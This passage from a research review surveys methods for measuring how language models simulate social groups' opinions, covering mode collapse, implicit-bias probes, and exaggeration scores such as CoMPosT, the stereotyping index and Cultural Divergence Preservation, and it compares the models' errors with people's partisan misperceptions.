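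*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared these approaches for groups such as Democrats, Republicans, men and women. It measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey. If 43 percent of gun owners support a ban and the model's figure is 50 percent, the error is 7 points. GPT-4's average error was 23 points when it stated percentages, 28 when it wrote out 30 answers in a row, and 55 when the researchers read the probabilities of the option letters. Assigning the same share to every option would have given an error of 36 points, so someone who looked only at the letter probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 described these groups less accurately than a uniform guess.

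A simpler experiment shows that ignorance was not the main cause. Meister and colleagues told models exactly how biased a coin was and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails did not match that bias, though the models could state it correctly or write a sequence of flips that roughly matched it. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) also found that, for most models, the percentages they stated came closest to real opinions.

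*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the percentages a model states for each answer to a survey question with the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. The two measures gave different most likely answers on 37 percent of questions from the World Values Survey. A model might therefore state correctly that most gun owners oppose a ban, then support the ban when answering as a gun owner.

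Stated percentages can also look better than they are, because models spread them too evenly. In the same study, Mongolia was OLMo-3.1-32B's second-best match among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, so evenly spread guesses match them well.

The exact request matters even more when no survey on the subject exists. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed abstract art and inkblots to people and to two small models and collected the words they associated with the images. A classifier then guessed from the words whether they belonged to a Republican or a Democrat. When GPT-4o mini answered as a member of one party, the classifier was right 50.5 percent of the time, no better than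 chance. When the model instead predicted how members of each party would respond, the classifier was right 90.4 percent of the time. For people, it was right 49.3 percent of the time on their own responses and 65 percent on their predictions. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed in what they saw, so the model had largely invented the difference it predicted. Distribution prompts may therefore work well on subjects that pollsters have covered for decades, such as gun policy, and badly on subjects they haven't, such as gun owners' taste in paintings.

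### The problem of the mode

A model that always gives the most likely answer (the mode) makes a group look more uniform than it is, even when the model's prior is correct, as in the guesses about gun owners' parties. A trait that 60 percent of members have appears in every simulated member.

The table applies this to three of Pew's findings, treating each as a yes-or-no question.

| | Real share, owners | Real share, non-owners | Simulated share, owners | Simulated share, non-owners |
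|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on assault-style weapons | 43% | 77% | 0% | 100% |
| Would keep people with mental illnesses from buying guns | 87% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Say that all or most of their friends own guns | 49% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A real gap of 34 points on the question about the ban becomes 100, while a gap of 39 points on the question about friends who own guns disappears. The same tendency can therefore make a model seem to exaggerate the difference between two groups on one question and miss it on another.

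A setting called temperature determines how often a model gives its less likely answers. At a temperature of 1, it chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities, so if two answers have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the first appears 60 percent of the time. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises the first answer's share to 69 percent. At zero, its share is 100 percent. But a temperature of 1 only helps if the probabilities are right, and Meister and colleagues note that they tend to bunch on a few options, especially after training on human feedback. When they adjusted GPT-4's temperature to correct this, the error of its letter probabilities fell from 55 points to 27.

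Newer models still simulate people whose answers vary too little. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 98.8 percent of the people simulated by GPT-6-sol put the same housing policy among their top two choices, compared with 33.7 percent of real respondents. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compared simulating individuals separately with requesting the whole population's answers at once. The separately simulated individuals clustered on one answer in 85 percent of cases, even on matters of taste such as food. In shopping experiments, *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that several models could predict which combinations of brand and promotion people would prefer, but did not reproduce the variety of human answers.

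A lopsided set of simulated gun owners is therefore weak evidence of a lopsided belief. Researchers should also ask the model for percentages before they conclude that it is wrong about the group. But someone who reads a hundred of its stories about gun owners gets the same lopsided picture whether or not the model holds that belief.

### Letting each answer set the next question

Psychologists can measure beliefs that people cannot easily put into numbers by asking a long series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Zhu and Griffiths tried this on GPT-4. They gave it a man's current age and asked what age he would live to. If the answer was 80, a program picked a random age between 1 and 80 for the next question. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each.

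Gun owners can illustrate why the method should work, although no study has used it on them. Suppose a model's prior is that a gun owner has a 69 percent chance of being Republican. In each round, the prompt includes whether an owner supports a ban on high-capacity magazines, and the model guesses the owner's party. A program then randomly draws the next owner's opinion using the rate of support Pew found for the guessed party, which is 31 percent among Republican owners and 73 percent among Democratic owners.

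By Bayes' rule, this model gives a supporter of the ban a 48.6 percent chance of being a Republican and an opponent an 85 percent chance. Suppose it names a party with those probabilities. If every chain starts with a Democrat, the model will name a Republican in 58 percent of them in the next round (0.73 × 0.486 + 0.27 × 0.85), 67 percent in the second and 69 percent in the third. If every chain starts with a Republican, the figures are 74, 70 and 69 percent. Both sets of chains converge on the model's prior, which is about 69 percent Republican.

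The reason is that another round leaves the prior unchanged. Once the parties occur at their prior rates, the opinions drawn from them occur at the rates the model expects, and its guesses average out to the prior again:

Σ P(party | opinion) × P(opinion) = P(party), summed over both opinions.

Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. It requires the model to sample answers in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. If the model always chose the likelier party, it would label every supporter of the ban a Democrat and every opponent a Republican. The chains would then settle at 47 percent Republican (0.27/(0.27 + 0.31)), although the model's prior would still be 69 percent.

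For lifespans, film lengths and cake baking times, GPT-4's answers settled on distributions that peaked at about the same values as people's. The two differed on the reigns of Pharaohs. People overestimate these because they assume modern lifespans, but GPT-4 was more accurate, so a model does not necessarily pick up a popular misconception. Zhu and Griffiths also used the chains to measure GPT-4's assumptions about causes. On three of four measures, these assumptions predicted its later judgments slightly better than a uniform prior did.

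The coin results are harder to interpret. Given the results of 10 coin flips, GPT-4 predicted the number of heads in 100, and its prediction set the odds for the next 10. The chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, as they do with people. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model with no prior belief about coins could produce the same result. If it turns 6 heads out of 10 into a prediction of 60 out of 100, the next 10 flips might give 7 heads or 5, and the count keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays.

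One test for a real prior is to start the chains at different values. A real prior should lead to the same result every time. A model that only repeats the observed share will instead end at all heads in 60 percent of chains if it starts with 6 heads, and in 30 percent if it starts with 3. gpt-4o-mini failed this test on coins, but all six models passed it on lifespans. Passing does not prove that the result is the prior, because the model that always named the likelier party would reach 47 percent from any starting point.

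### Indirect cues

Almost every prompt about people so far has named the group, and developers train chatbots to be careful about named groups. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that when GPT-4 was given ambiguous questions from a standard bias test, it correctly replied 98 percent of the time that it lacked the information to answer. Other methods try to get around this caution.

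One way is to suggest the group through how a person writes. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models statements in African American English or standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and compared the probabilities of adjectives describing the speaker. GPT-4 most strongly associated African American English with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments going back to 1933.

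Many African Americans do not write in the dialect, so the two prompts describe different sets of people, and the contrast does not show that the first list is GPT-4's true belief and the second a mask. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar explained the results, and found that it could not fully explain them. Their experiment is good evidence that careful answers about a named group do not guarantee fair treatment of its members.

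Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so they gave it a shuffled list of words and had it write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women plus the share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype of men, minus 1. If Julia gets only wedding words and Ben only office words, the score is 1. If 3 of Julia's 7 words and 6 of Ben's 7 fit, it is 0.29. Across eight models, they found bias on 19 of 21 topics, including race and weapons. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

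This perfect split may partly reflect the problem of the mode, since a model that gave one pairing only a slightly higher probability could still choose it every time. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) points out that the test also requires researchers to fix the groups and traits in advance. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), some of the measured bias shrinks when models reason before they answer, and psychologists still disagree about what the original test measures in people.

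Users can give cues about themselves too. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations in which users asked three small models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise the user's group from a model's internal activity. They also checked which group the model assigned the highest probability and asked it questions whose answers depended on who the user was. Stereotypical interests changed what the models inferred, especially about gender and race. In one example, a user said he was male, but the model identified him as a woman after he talked about hobbies such as clothing design.

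The model probably uses the information the probe found, because the researchers could bring the model back to the user's stated identity by changing its internal activity along the probe's direction. The probe alone would not show this, since a probe can find information that a model never uses.

However, these experiments measure P(group | trait) rather than the prior, P(trait | group). If a chatbot treats a user with a gun as a man, that does not show what rate of gun ownership it would predict among men.

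### Wording and option order

A model's answers can change with the wording of the question, so a sceptic could object that it has no stable prior. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites research in which paraphrasing a political statement turned a model's agreement into disagreement. The order of the options can also matter, so *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested survey questions with the answers running from "very important" to "not at all important" and in reverse. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. An effect of that size could hide much of the difference between gun owners and non-owners on most gun policies.

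A model's answer can change with the wording of a prompt or the order of its options, so researchers usually average over many versions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the options in half of its samples. If a model's average answer is 0.6 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the combined average is 0.5, which cancels out the model's preference for a position in the list. Bai and colleagues similarly vary the instructions and shuffle the words.

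Overall patterns seem much more stable than single answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) changed the position of the "unknown" option in a bias test. The model switched between answering and declining to answer on 7.8 percent of the questions, but the stereotyped share of the answers it gave stayed between 93.7 and 95.8 percent. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, the simulated population differed from the real one by an average of 31 points with the options in their original order and 33 points with them shuffled. The six prompts in *Marked Personas* produced no significant differences in the most distinctive words. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) used a similar word count, which a second phrasing changed significantly in only one of five models. Larger models also tend to be more consistent, as *Persona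 Non Grata* (2026) found with 41 personas, including a Democrat and a Republican.

The objection therefore applies to results that rest on a single prompt, but it does not show that there is nothing stable to measure. Averaging across wordings removes errors that point in different directions, but not a habit that every wording triggers, such as choosing the most likely answer or being polite about a named group. It also does not reconcile methods that measure different things. If a study reports that a model represents 95 percent of gun owners as Republicans, readers need to know whether the model stated that percentage or whether 95 of the 100 owners it invented were Republicans.

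## How exaggeration is scored

A survey percentage is enough to check a single claim, such as "95 percent of gun owners are Republicans." It is less useful when a model writes a forum comment as a gun owner or answers dozens of questions on behalf of many groups. For these cases, researchers have devised scores that express the exaggeration as one number. CoMPosT scores free text, the stereotyping index scores survey answers, and Cultural Divergence Preservation scores the differences between countries.

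### Words that set a group apart

To score free text, researchers first need to know which words a model uses unusually often for a group. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues find these words with a statistical test, the marked-words method. Suppose a model writes 10,000 words about gun owners and 10,000 about people in general, and uses "freedom" 40 times in the first set and 10 times in the second (the numbers are invented). The difference in log-odds is

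ln(40/9,960) − ln(10/9,990) = 1.39

Dividing this by its standard error, roughly √(1/40 + 1/10) = 0.35, gives a z-score of 3.9. The threshold is 1.96, which chance would exceed about one time in 40, so "freedom" counts as a marked word. A word used 4 times in the first set and once in the second would have the same ratio but a z-score of only 1.2, so it would not count. The full method also adds a small amount to each count, depending on how common the word is in the other texts, so that a few uses of a rare word matter less. For a group such as Black women, a word has to pass the test against texts about white people and again against texts about men.

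Counting words from a list of known stereotypes is simpler than the marked-words method, but it can give misleading results. When Cheng and colleagues tried it, they found more words from the list of stereotypes about Black people in GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people than in its descriptions of Black people. The model called both groups "tall" and "athletic". The marked-words method tests thousands of words, so some will pass by chance, but two other statistical methods picked out many of the same words.

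### CoMPosT

A marked word is distinctive, but not necessarily exaggerated. Real gun owners presumably write about guns more than other people do. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng and colleagues therefore test whether the group's marked words displace the subject the model was supposed to discuss. A gun owner's comment about laptops can show how the score works, although gun owners were not among the 14 groups they tested.

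The method uses three prompts and collects 100 comments from each. One asks for a gun owner's comment on laptops. Another replaces the gun owner with "a person", which shows what the model writes about laptops by default. The last asks for a gun owner's comment without giving a topic, which shows what the model typically writes for a gun owner.

The individuation test checks whether the gun owner's comments on laptops differ from the default person's. A program turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier is trained on 80 percent of the comments to tell the two sets apart, and then sorts the remaining 20 percent. If it is right only half the time, the gun owner writes about laptops like the default person and cannot be a caricature.

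The exaggeration score requires an axis that runs from the topic to the group. The marked-words method finds the words that separate the gun owner's comments without a topic (perhaps "rifle", "range" and "rights") from the default person's comments on laptops ("battery", "screen" and "processor"). The axis is the average embedding of the gun-owner words minus the average embedding of the laptop words. Cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely a comment's embedding points along the axis. The score rescales the average similarity:

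exaggeration = (gun owner on laptops − person on laptops) / (gun owner without a topic − person on laptops)

Suppose the average similarity is −0.30 for the default person's comments on laptops and 0.40 for the gun owner's comments without a topic. If the gun owner's comments on laptops average 0.26, their score is (0.26 + 0.30)/(0.40 + 0.30) = 0.8, so they read mostly like generic gun-owner talk. If they average −0.23, their score is 0.1 and they are mainly about laptops.

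Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4's simulations of social groups in two settings: forum comments on 30 topics, each with a general and a specific version, and interviews using 30 contentious Pew questions. In the interviews, the classifier identified every group more than 95 percent of the time, so individuation was uniformly high and only the exaggeration score could separate the groups. In the forum, simulations of nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative people had the highest exaggeration scores. In the interviews, 80-year-olds replaced Black people among the top five. Men and women scored lowest.

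General, uncontroversial topics produced the most exaggeration, with health, philosophy and religion at the top. The score fell as the topic narrowed from "health" to a question such as "To what extent do you think social media is bad for your mental health?" A plausible reason is that a vague topic gives the model little to discuss, so it relies on what it associates with the group. If gun owners follow the same pattern, GPT-4 would caricature them more when it has them discuss health than when it has them discuss a particular gun law.

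Another test, with simulated Twitter users, shows why the two steps are separate. The classifier recognised Democrats more often than Republicans (94 versus 88 percent), but the Republicans had higher exaggeration scores.

The score misses stereotypes that stay on topic. The women GPT-4 simulated wrote about how a new vacuum cleaner had made their cleaning routine easier, and they scored low even though its simulations of other groups did not dwell on housework. Men may score low partly because the default "person" tends to be a man, so the score compares simulated men with a default much like them. When the topic is closely tied to the group, as gun laws are to gun owners, the two ends of the scale are close together, so small differences in wording can change the score a lot.

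The caricature that CoMPosT measures may matter beyond single comments. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) put caricatured personas into simulated social networks. The instructions describing each persona polarized the networks politically more than demographic labels alone did.

### The stereotyping index

CoMPosT compares a model only with itself, but researchers can compare survey answers with those of real people. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, do this to measure how strongly group membership predicts an answer. Their measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that membership explains:

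η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

η² is 0 if all groups have the same average answer and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer and the groups differ. The stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the human η², so a positive value means that group membership explains more of the variation in the model's answers than in human answers.

For example, if support for a ban on assault-style weapons counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the averages in Pew's figures are 0.43 for gun owners and 0.77 for non-owners. Owners are 32 percent of adults, so the variation between the groups is 0.32 × 0.68 × 0.34² = 0.025. The total variation is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224, so ownership explains 11 percent of it. The share is small because each group is divided. If a model put support at 20 percent among owners and 95 percent among non-owners, ownership would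 explain 59 percent, and the index would be 0.48.

Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey of American adults and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each question, the models received the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents. Each model answered both single-answer and distribution prompts.

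The most striking result was for confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation among real people and up to about 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Between 13 and 24 percent of real people in each political category had a great deal of confidence in banks. On whether men should work while women look after the home, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation among people and 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers.

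These are extreme cases. The median index ranged from 0.03 to 0.14 across combinations of model and prompt, excluding one that mostly produced unusable answers. The American part covers only three questions, on happiness, banks and women's role, because η² requires answers that can be put in order. It omits the survey's one gun question, on whether buyers should need a police permit.

To cover the other questions, Chen and colleagues also calculated Cramér's V, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the table of groups and answers departs from what one would expect if the two were unrelated. In the assault-weapons example, V is 0.34 for real people and 0.77 for the model. On the American survey, with the single-answer prompt, the median V was 0.15 higher for Sonnet than for people, and the difference was statistically significant for 22 of 40 combinations of question and group. Because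 V does not assign numbers to the answers, this shows that the exaggeration does not come merely from how the researchers numbered them.

Sample size is a more serious problem. With *k* groups and *n* respondents, group membership explains on average (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the variation in answers even when the answers are unrelated to it. With 100 respondents, that is 6 percent for seven political categories and about 1 percent for a comparison of men and women. This bias is negligible in the human figures, which come from thousands of respondents, but not in the model figures. Chance cannot explain a figure of 67 percent, but it could account for much of a median index of 0.03 to 0.10 when there are many groups. Resampling the same respondents to calculate a margin of error, as Chen and colleagues do, does not remove the bias, which also affects Cramér's V.

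More capable models did not exaggerate less. With the distribution prompt, Sonnet's median index was 0.10 on both surveys, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Haiku. The index stayed positive even though the distribution prompt reproduced Americans' overall answers almost exactly, so a good overall match does not rule out exaggeration. The models relied heavily on demographics, but this did not help them predict individuals' answers. On the World Values Survey, their single answers were right 17 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a simple table of the most common answer for each type of person.

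Companies use simulated respondents to decide which groups to target, so Chen and colleagues estimated how exaggeration would affect those decisions by comparing the share of each group at the high end of the answer scale. Sonnet's single answers made the gap between the highest and lowest groups 2.3 times too large on the American survey and 2.5 times too large on the World Values Survey. The group that ranked highest in Sonnet's answers was the wrong one in 50 percent of cases on the American survey and 72 percent on the World Values Survey. Some of these mistakes would do little harm because the real groups hardly differ, but invented divisions are more serious. On 28 percent of the World Values Survey comparisons, Sonnet's groups differed by at least 25 points where real groups differed by 10 at most. In one case, attitudes to government responsibility differed between education levels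 by less than 5 points among real people and by 74 points among Sonnet's simulated respondents.

### Cultural Divergence Preservation

The third score was designed for countries, though the same formula works for any set of groups. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, start from the share of each country's respondents who choose each answer. They average these distributions across countries, giving every country equal weight, and measure how far each country is from the average:

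CD = the mean of D(country's answers, average of all countries), over all questions and countries

CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the human answers

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no answers. A CDP of 100 percent means that simulated countries differ from one another as much as real ones do. Chae and colleagues call lower values flattening and higher values caricature.

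CDP percentages are easy to misread because divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference. For example, the two "countries" could be gun owners and non-owners, with 43 and 77 percent in favour of a ban. If a model answered 26 and 94 percent, the gap would double from 34 to 68 points, but CDP would be 476 percent.

Chae and colleagues found the same relationship in a controlled test. They took real answers from the World Values Survey and moved each country 20 percent of the way towards the average, which reduced CDP to 62 percent. Increasing the differences between countries by half raised it to 254 percent. They also calculated the usual measure of error, the distance between each country's altered and real answers. When they removed every national difference, this error was only 9 percent of the median error of actual simulations. A researcher who checked only the usual measure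 could easily miss that all the countries had become identical.

The researchers then had four open models answer six World Values Survey questions for six countries and a 50-item personality test for three. They simulated 300 people per country with each kind of prompt. Prompts that gave only the country produced a CDP of 184 to 501 percent, depending on the model and survey. Personas with detailed demographics, beliefs and habits produced 14 to 59 percent. If the prompts had stretched or shrunk every real difference equally, the simulated differences would be about 1.4 to 2.2 times the real size with the country-only prompts and 0.4 to 0.8 times with the detailed personas.

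The detailed personas still had the lowest ordinary error in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. Their attributes came from the same list for every country, which may explain some of the flattening. A CDP near 100 percent does not guarantee accuracy either. Gemma-3-4B reached a CDP of 99 percent on the World Values Survey with short personas expanded into profiles, but had one of the largest errors in the study.

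The wording of the bare prompt could also explain its result. It told the model to answer as "an average human being" from the country, and the researchers repeated it 300 times. A model could reasonably give the same typical answer each time, and the simulated countries would then differ sharply from one another because there was no disagreement within any of them.

### When flattening passes for exaggeration

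The stereotyping index has the same weakness, because it can rise even when the groups are no further apart. Suppose two equally large groups average 2.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale. Each average is 0.2 from the overall average of 3, so the variance between the groups is 0.2² = 0.04. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, group membership explains 0.04/(0.04 + 1) = 4 percent of the variance. If a model keeps both averages but reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, membership explains 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04) = 50 percent, and the index rises to 0.46.

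A standard deviation of 0.2 requires answers that can fall between whole points, for example when researchers score each simulated person by the average answer implied by the model's probabilities. With whole-number answers, the smallest standard deviation at these averages is 0.4, which occurs when four fifths of each group answer 3. Group membership then explains 20 percent of the variance, still five times the real share. This flattening raises CDP even more, to above 800 percent if the real answers form a bell shape across all five points.

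Researchers can tell the two errors apart by measuring both the standard deviation within each group and the signed gap between the group averages. They should express the gap in points on the answer scale and compare both figures with those for real people. The table shows what these figures add to η².

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Share explained (η²) | Gap relative to real gap | Spread relative to real spread |
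|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.8 and 3.2 | 1 | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| Flattened within groups | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Exaggerated between groups | 2.0 and 4.0 | 1 | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| Wider gap and wider spread | 2.7 and 3.3 | 1.5 | 4% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Groups reversed | 3.2 and 2.8 | 1 | 4% | −1 | 1 |

For two equal groups, η² depends only on the gap between their means divided by the standard deviation within them, so it cannot show whether the gap or the standard deviation changed. The figure of 67 percent for banks could therefore come from political groups that are too far apart, too uniform, or both. The inflated gaps in the targeting exercise suggest that the groups do move apart, but those gaps compare the share of people at the high end of the scale, which also changes when a model always gives the most likely answer. The review *This human study did not involve human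 subjects* (2026) notes that simulations tend to make both errors, producing larger effects and less varied answers than human studies.

The last row of the table shows that η² also doesn't measure direction. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that CDP doesn't either, so two countries could swap places without changing the CDP score.

Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) found such a reversal in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, which used a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. In France, people aged 18 to 34 averaged 5.05 and people aged 65 or over averaged 4.06. When Mistral Small 4 answered as members of these groups, the averages were 5.09 and 6.02, so the gap was almost the right size but in the wrong direction. DeepSeek V4 Flash's averages were 4.34 and 3.40. The direction was right and the size of the gap nearly so, but both groups came out about 0.7 points less lonely than they are.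 The averages are therefore worth reporting alongside the gap.

A score that accounts for direction can still fail to separate the two errors. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) counts how many of 96 demographic differences in a Lithuanian workplace survey have the same sign in the model as in people, then lowers the score if the model's differences are too large or too small on average. But it measures each difference by Cohen's *d*, the gap divided by the standard deviation. In the example above, flattening the groups would raise *d* from 0.4 to 2 without changing the gap.

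A rank correlation doesn't change if a model doubles every gap between groups, so it can't detect that kind of exaggeration. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 predicted answers to 22 new questions in a survey of the Baltimore area before anyone had answered them. It ranked the questions by the gap between city and county residents almost as well as possible, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation for the gap between conservatives and liberals was only 0.08, but the rankings from two random halves of the human respondents correlated at only 0.35, so much of the real ranking was noise. The paper reports variance separately, and the model's was too low, averaging 0.06 compared with 0.10 among people.

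That variance covers the whole sample, so it mixes disagreement within groups with differences between them. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) has the same limitation. On a question about strong leaders, its three language models produced between 32 and 46 percent of the real variance. To measure flattening within groups, researchers have to calculate the spread separately for each group. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) does this with the variation ratio, the share of a group's members who do not give its most common answer. On an abortion question, more than 95 percent of members gave the same answer in 40 percent of the real American subgroups. A simulated group that agrees this much is therefore not necessarily flattened, and researchers have to compare it with the same real group. Overall, the models' subgroups were still more uniform than the real ones.

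A model can match the gap and spread on every question and still produce unrealistic people. For example, it could simulate the right number of gun owners who support a ban on assault-style weapons and the right number who belong to the National Rifle Association, but never simulate a member who supports the ban. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compare whole sets of 100 answers. For each real person, they measure the distance to the most similar simulated person and to the most similar other real person. They then divide the 95th percentile of the first distance by the 95th percentile of the second. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as another human sample would.

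On American answers to the World Values Survey, the ratio for six models ranged from 1.20 to 1.28. A program that drew each answer independently from the real frequencies did better, at 1.16, although it ignored how a person's opinions are connected. When the distance was measured in the opposite direction, from simulated people to real ones, Llama-3.3-70B had a ratio of 0.72, which means its simulated people clustered close to typical respondents and left out the unusual ones. On an American election survey, gpt-5.4-nano had a ratio of 1.17 in this direction, because it invented people whose combinations of opinions were unlike those of any real respondent.

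## Evidence on political groups and gun owners

Americans have exaggerated ideas about the country's political parties, so a model's errors can be compared with theirs. *The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017) reports a March 2015 survey in which 1,000 Americans estimated what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to four groups that people associate with that party.

| | Real share | Average guess | Democrats' guess | Republicans' guess |
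|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Democrats who are** | | | | |
| Black | 24% | 42% | 39% | 46% |
| Union members | 11% | 39% | 37% | 44% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 32% | 29% | 38% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 9% | 29% | 25% | 36% |
| **Republicans who** | | | | |
| Earn over $250,000 a year | 2% | 38% | 44% | 33% |
| Are evangelical | 34% | 42% | 44% | 43% |
| Live in the South | 36% | 40% | 44% | 40% |
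| Are 65 or older | 21% | 39% | 44% | 38% |

The guesses were too high by 342 percent on average, or by 157 percent without the question about rich Republicans. Ahler and Sood's experiments suggest that the errors reflect real beliefs about the parties rather than general trouble with percentages. People who followed politics most closely had the most exaggerated beliefs about seven of the eight groups.

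People seem to do better when they estimate opinions. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, asked participants to place 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans on an 11-point scale for abortion, border control or gun control. Across five studies with 9,405 people, participants overstated the extremity of the average partisan about as often as they understated it. But they thought each party was less than half as varied as it is, and they were nearly as wrong about their own party as about the other. Paying them for accuracy did not change this. In this report's terms, participants flattened the parties but did not consistently caricature them.

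*Experimental measurement of misperception in political beliefs* also paid participants for accuracy and had them state probabilities for how individual survey respondents had voted in 2016. Participants' beliefs were less biased than earlier research had found. But some errors about opinions are still very large. The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party "the Enemy"?* cites a 2024 survey in which Democrats guessed that 47 percent of Republicans would call violence against Democrats justified, when the real figure was 13 percent.

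In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for environmentally friendly products by about 1.5 standard deviations. A chatbot playing a Republican came much closer to Republicans' actual level of support.

### Where models place the parties

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues compared models' answers about Democrats and Republicans with partisans' own answers and with people's guesses about each party. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. In one, people place themselves on a scale from 1 (a government health insurance plan) to 7 (private insurance), and in a companion question they place the Democratic or the Republican Party on that scale. The researchers put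 the companion questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B. They also used a moral questionnaire that 450 Democrats and 266 Republicans had completed.

On the ANES questions, all six models made the gap between the parties larger than both the real gap and the gap people guessed. The table gives the health insurance figures for two models and the average gap on the nine questions that use a seven-point scale.

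| | Republicans, health insurance | Democrats, health insurance | Gap | Average gap, nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans' own positions | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| People's guesses | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Jeoung and colleagues test for a kernel of truth with a formula from Bordalo and colleagues:

predicted Republican average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

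If γ (gamma) is 0, the prediction is correct. If it is 1, the model places Republicans too far from Democrats by the full size of the real gap between them. For GPT-3.5 on health insurance, 6.9 = 4.9 + 1.8γ, so γ is 1.1. Averaged over the ten questions, γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, compared with 0.44 for people.

The parties differed by only 0.27 points on the question about women's role, so even a modest error on it produces a very large γ. Without that question, people's average falls sharply to 0.13 and GPT-4's rises from 0.89 to 1.0, which strengthens the conclusion that models exaggerated more than people. The moral questionnaire gave weaker results, with averages between −0.33 for Llama 3 8B and 0.90 for Qwen2.5 72B.

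A positive γ shows that a model exaggerates in the right direction, but a simpler test of the kernel of truth is whether it puts the parties in the right order. GPT-3.5 did so on all ten ANES questions and Llama 2 on nine. On the tenth, about the rights of people accused of crimes, Llama 2 gave both parties the same position.

Jeoung and colleagues also tested whether representative answers cause the exaggeration. They divided each error by a measure of how representative the party's most distinctive answers are. The result, ε, was positive for both parties in four of the six models. A positive ε adds little by itself, because it occurs whenever a model places Republicans too far right and Democrats too far left, whatever the cause.

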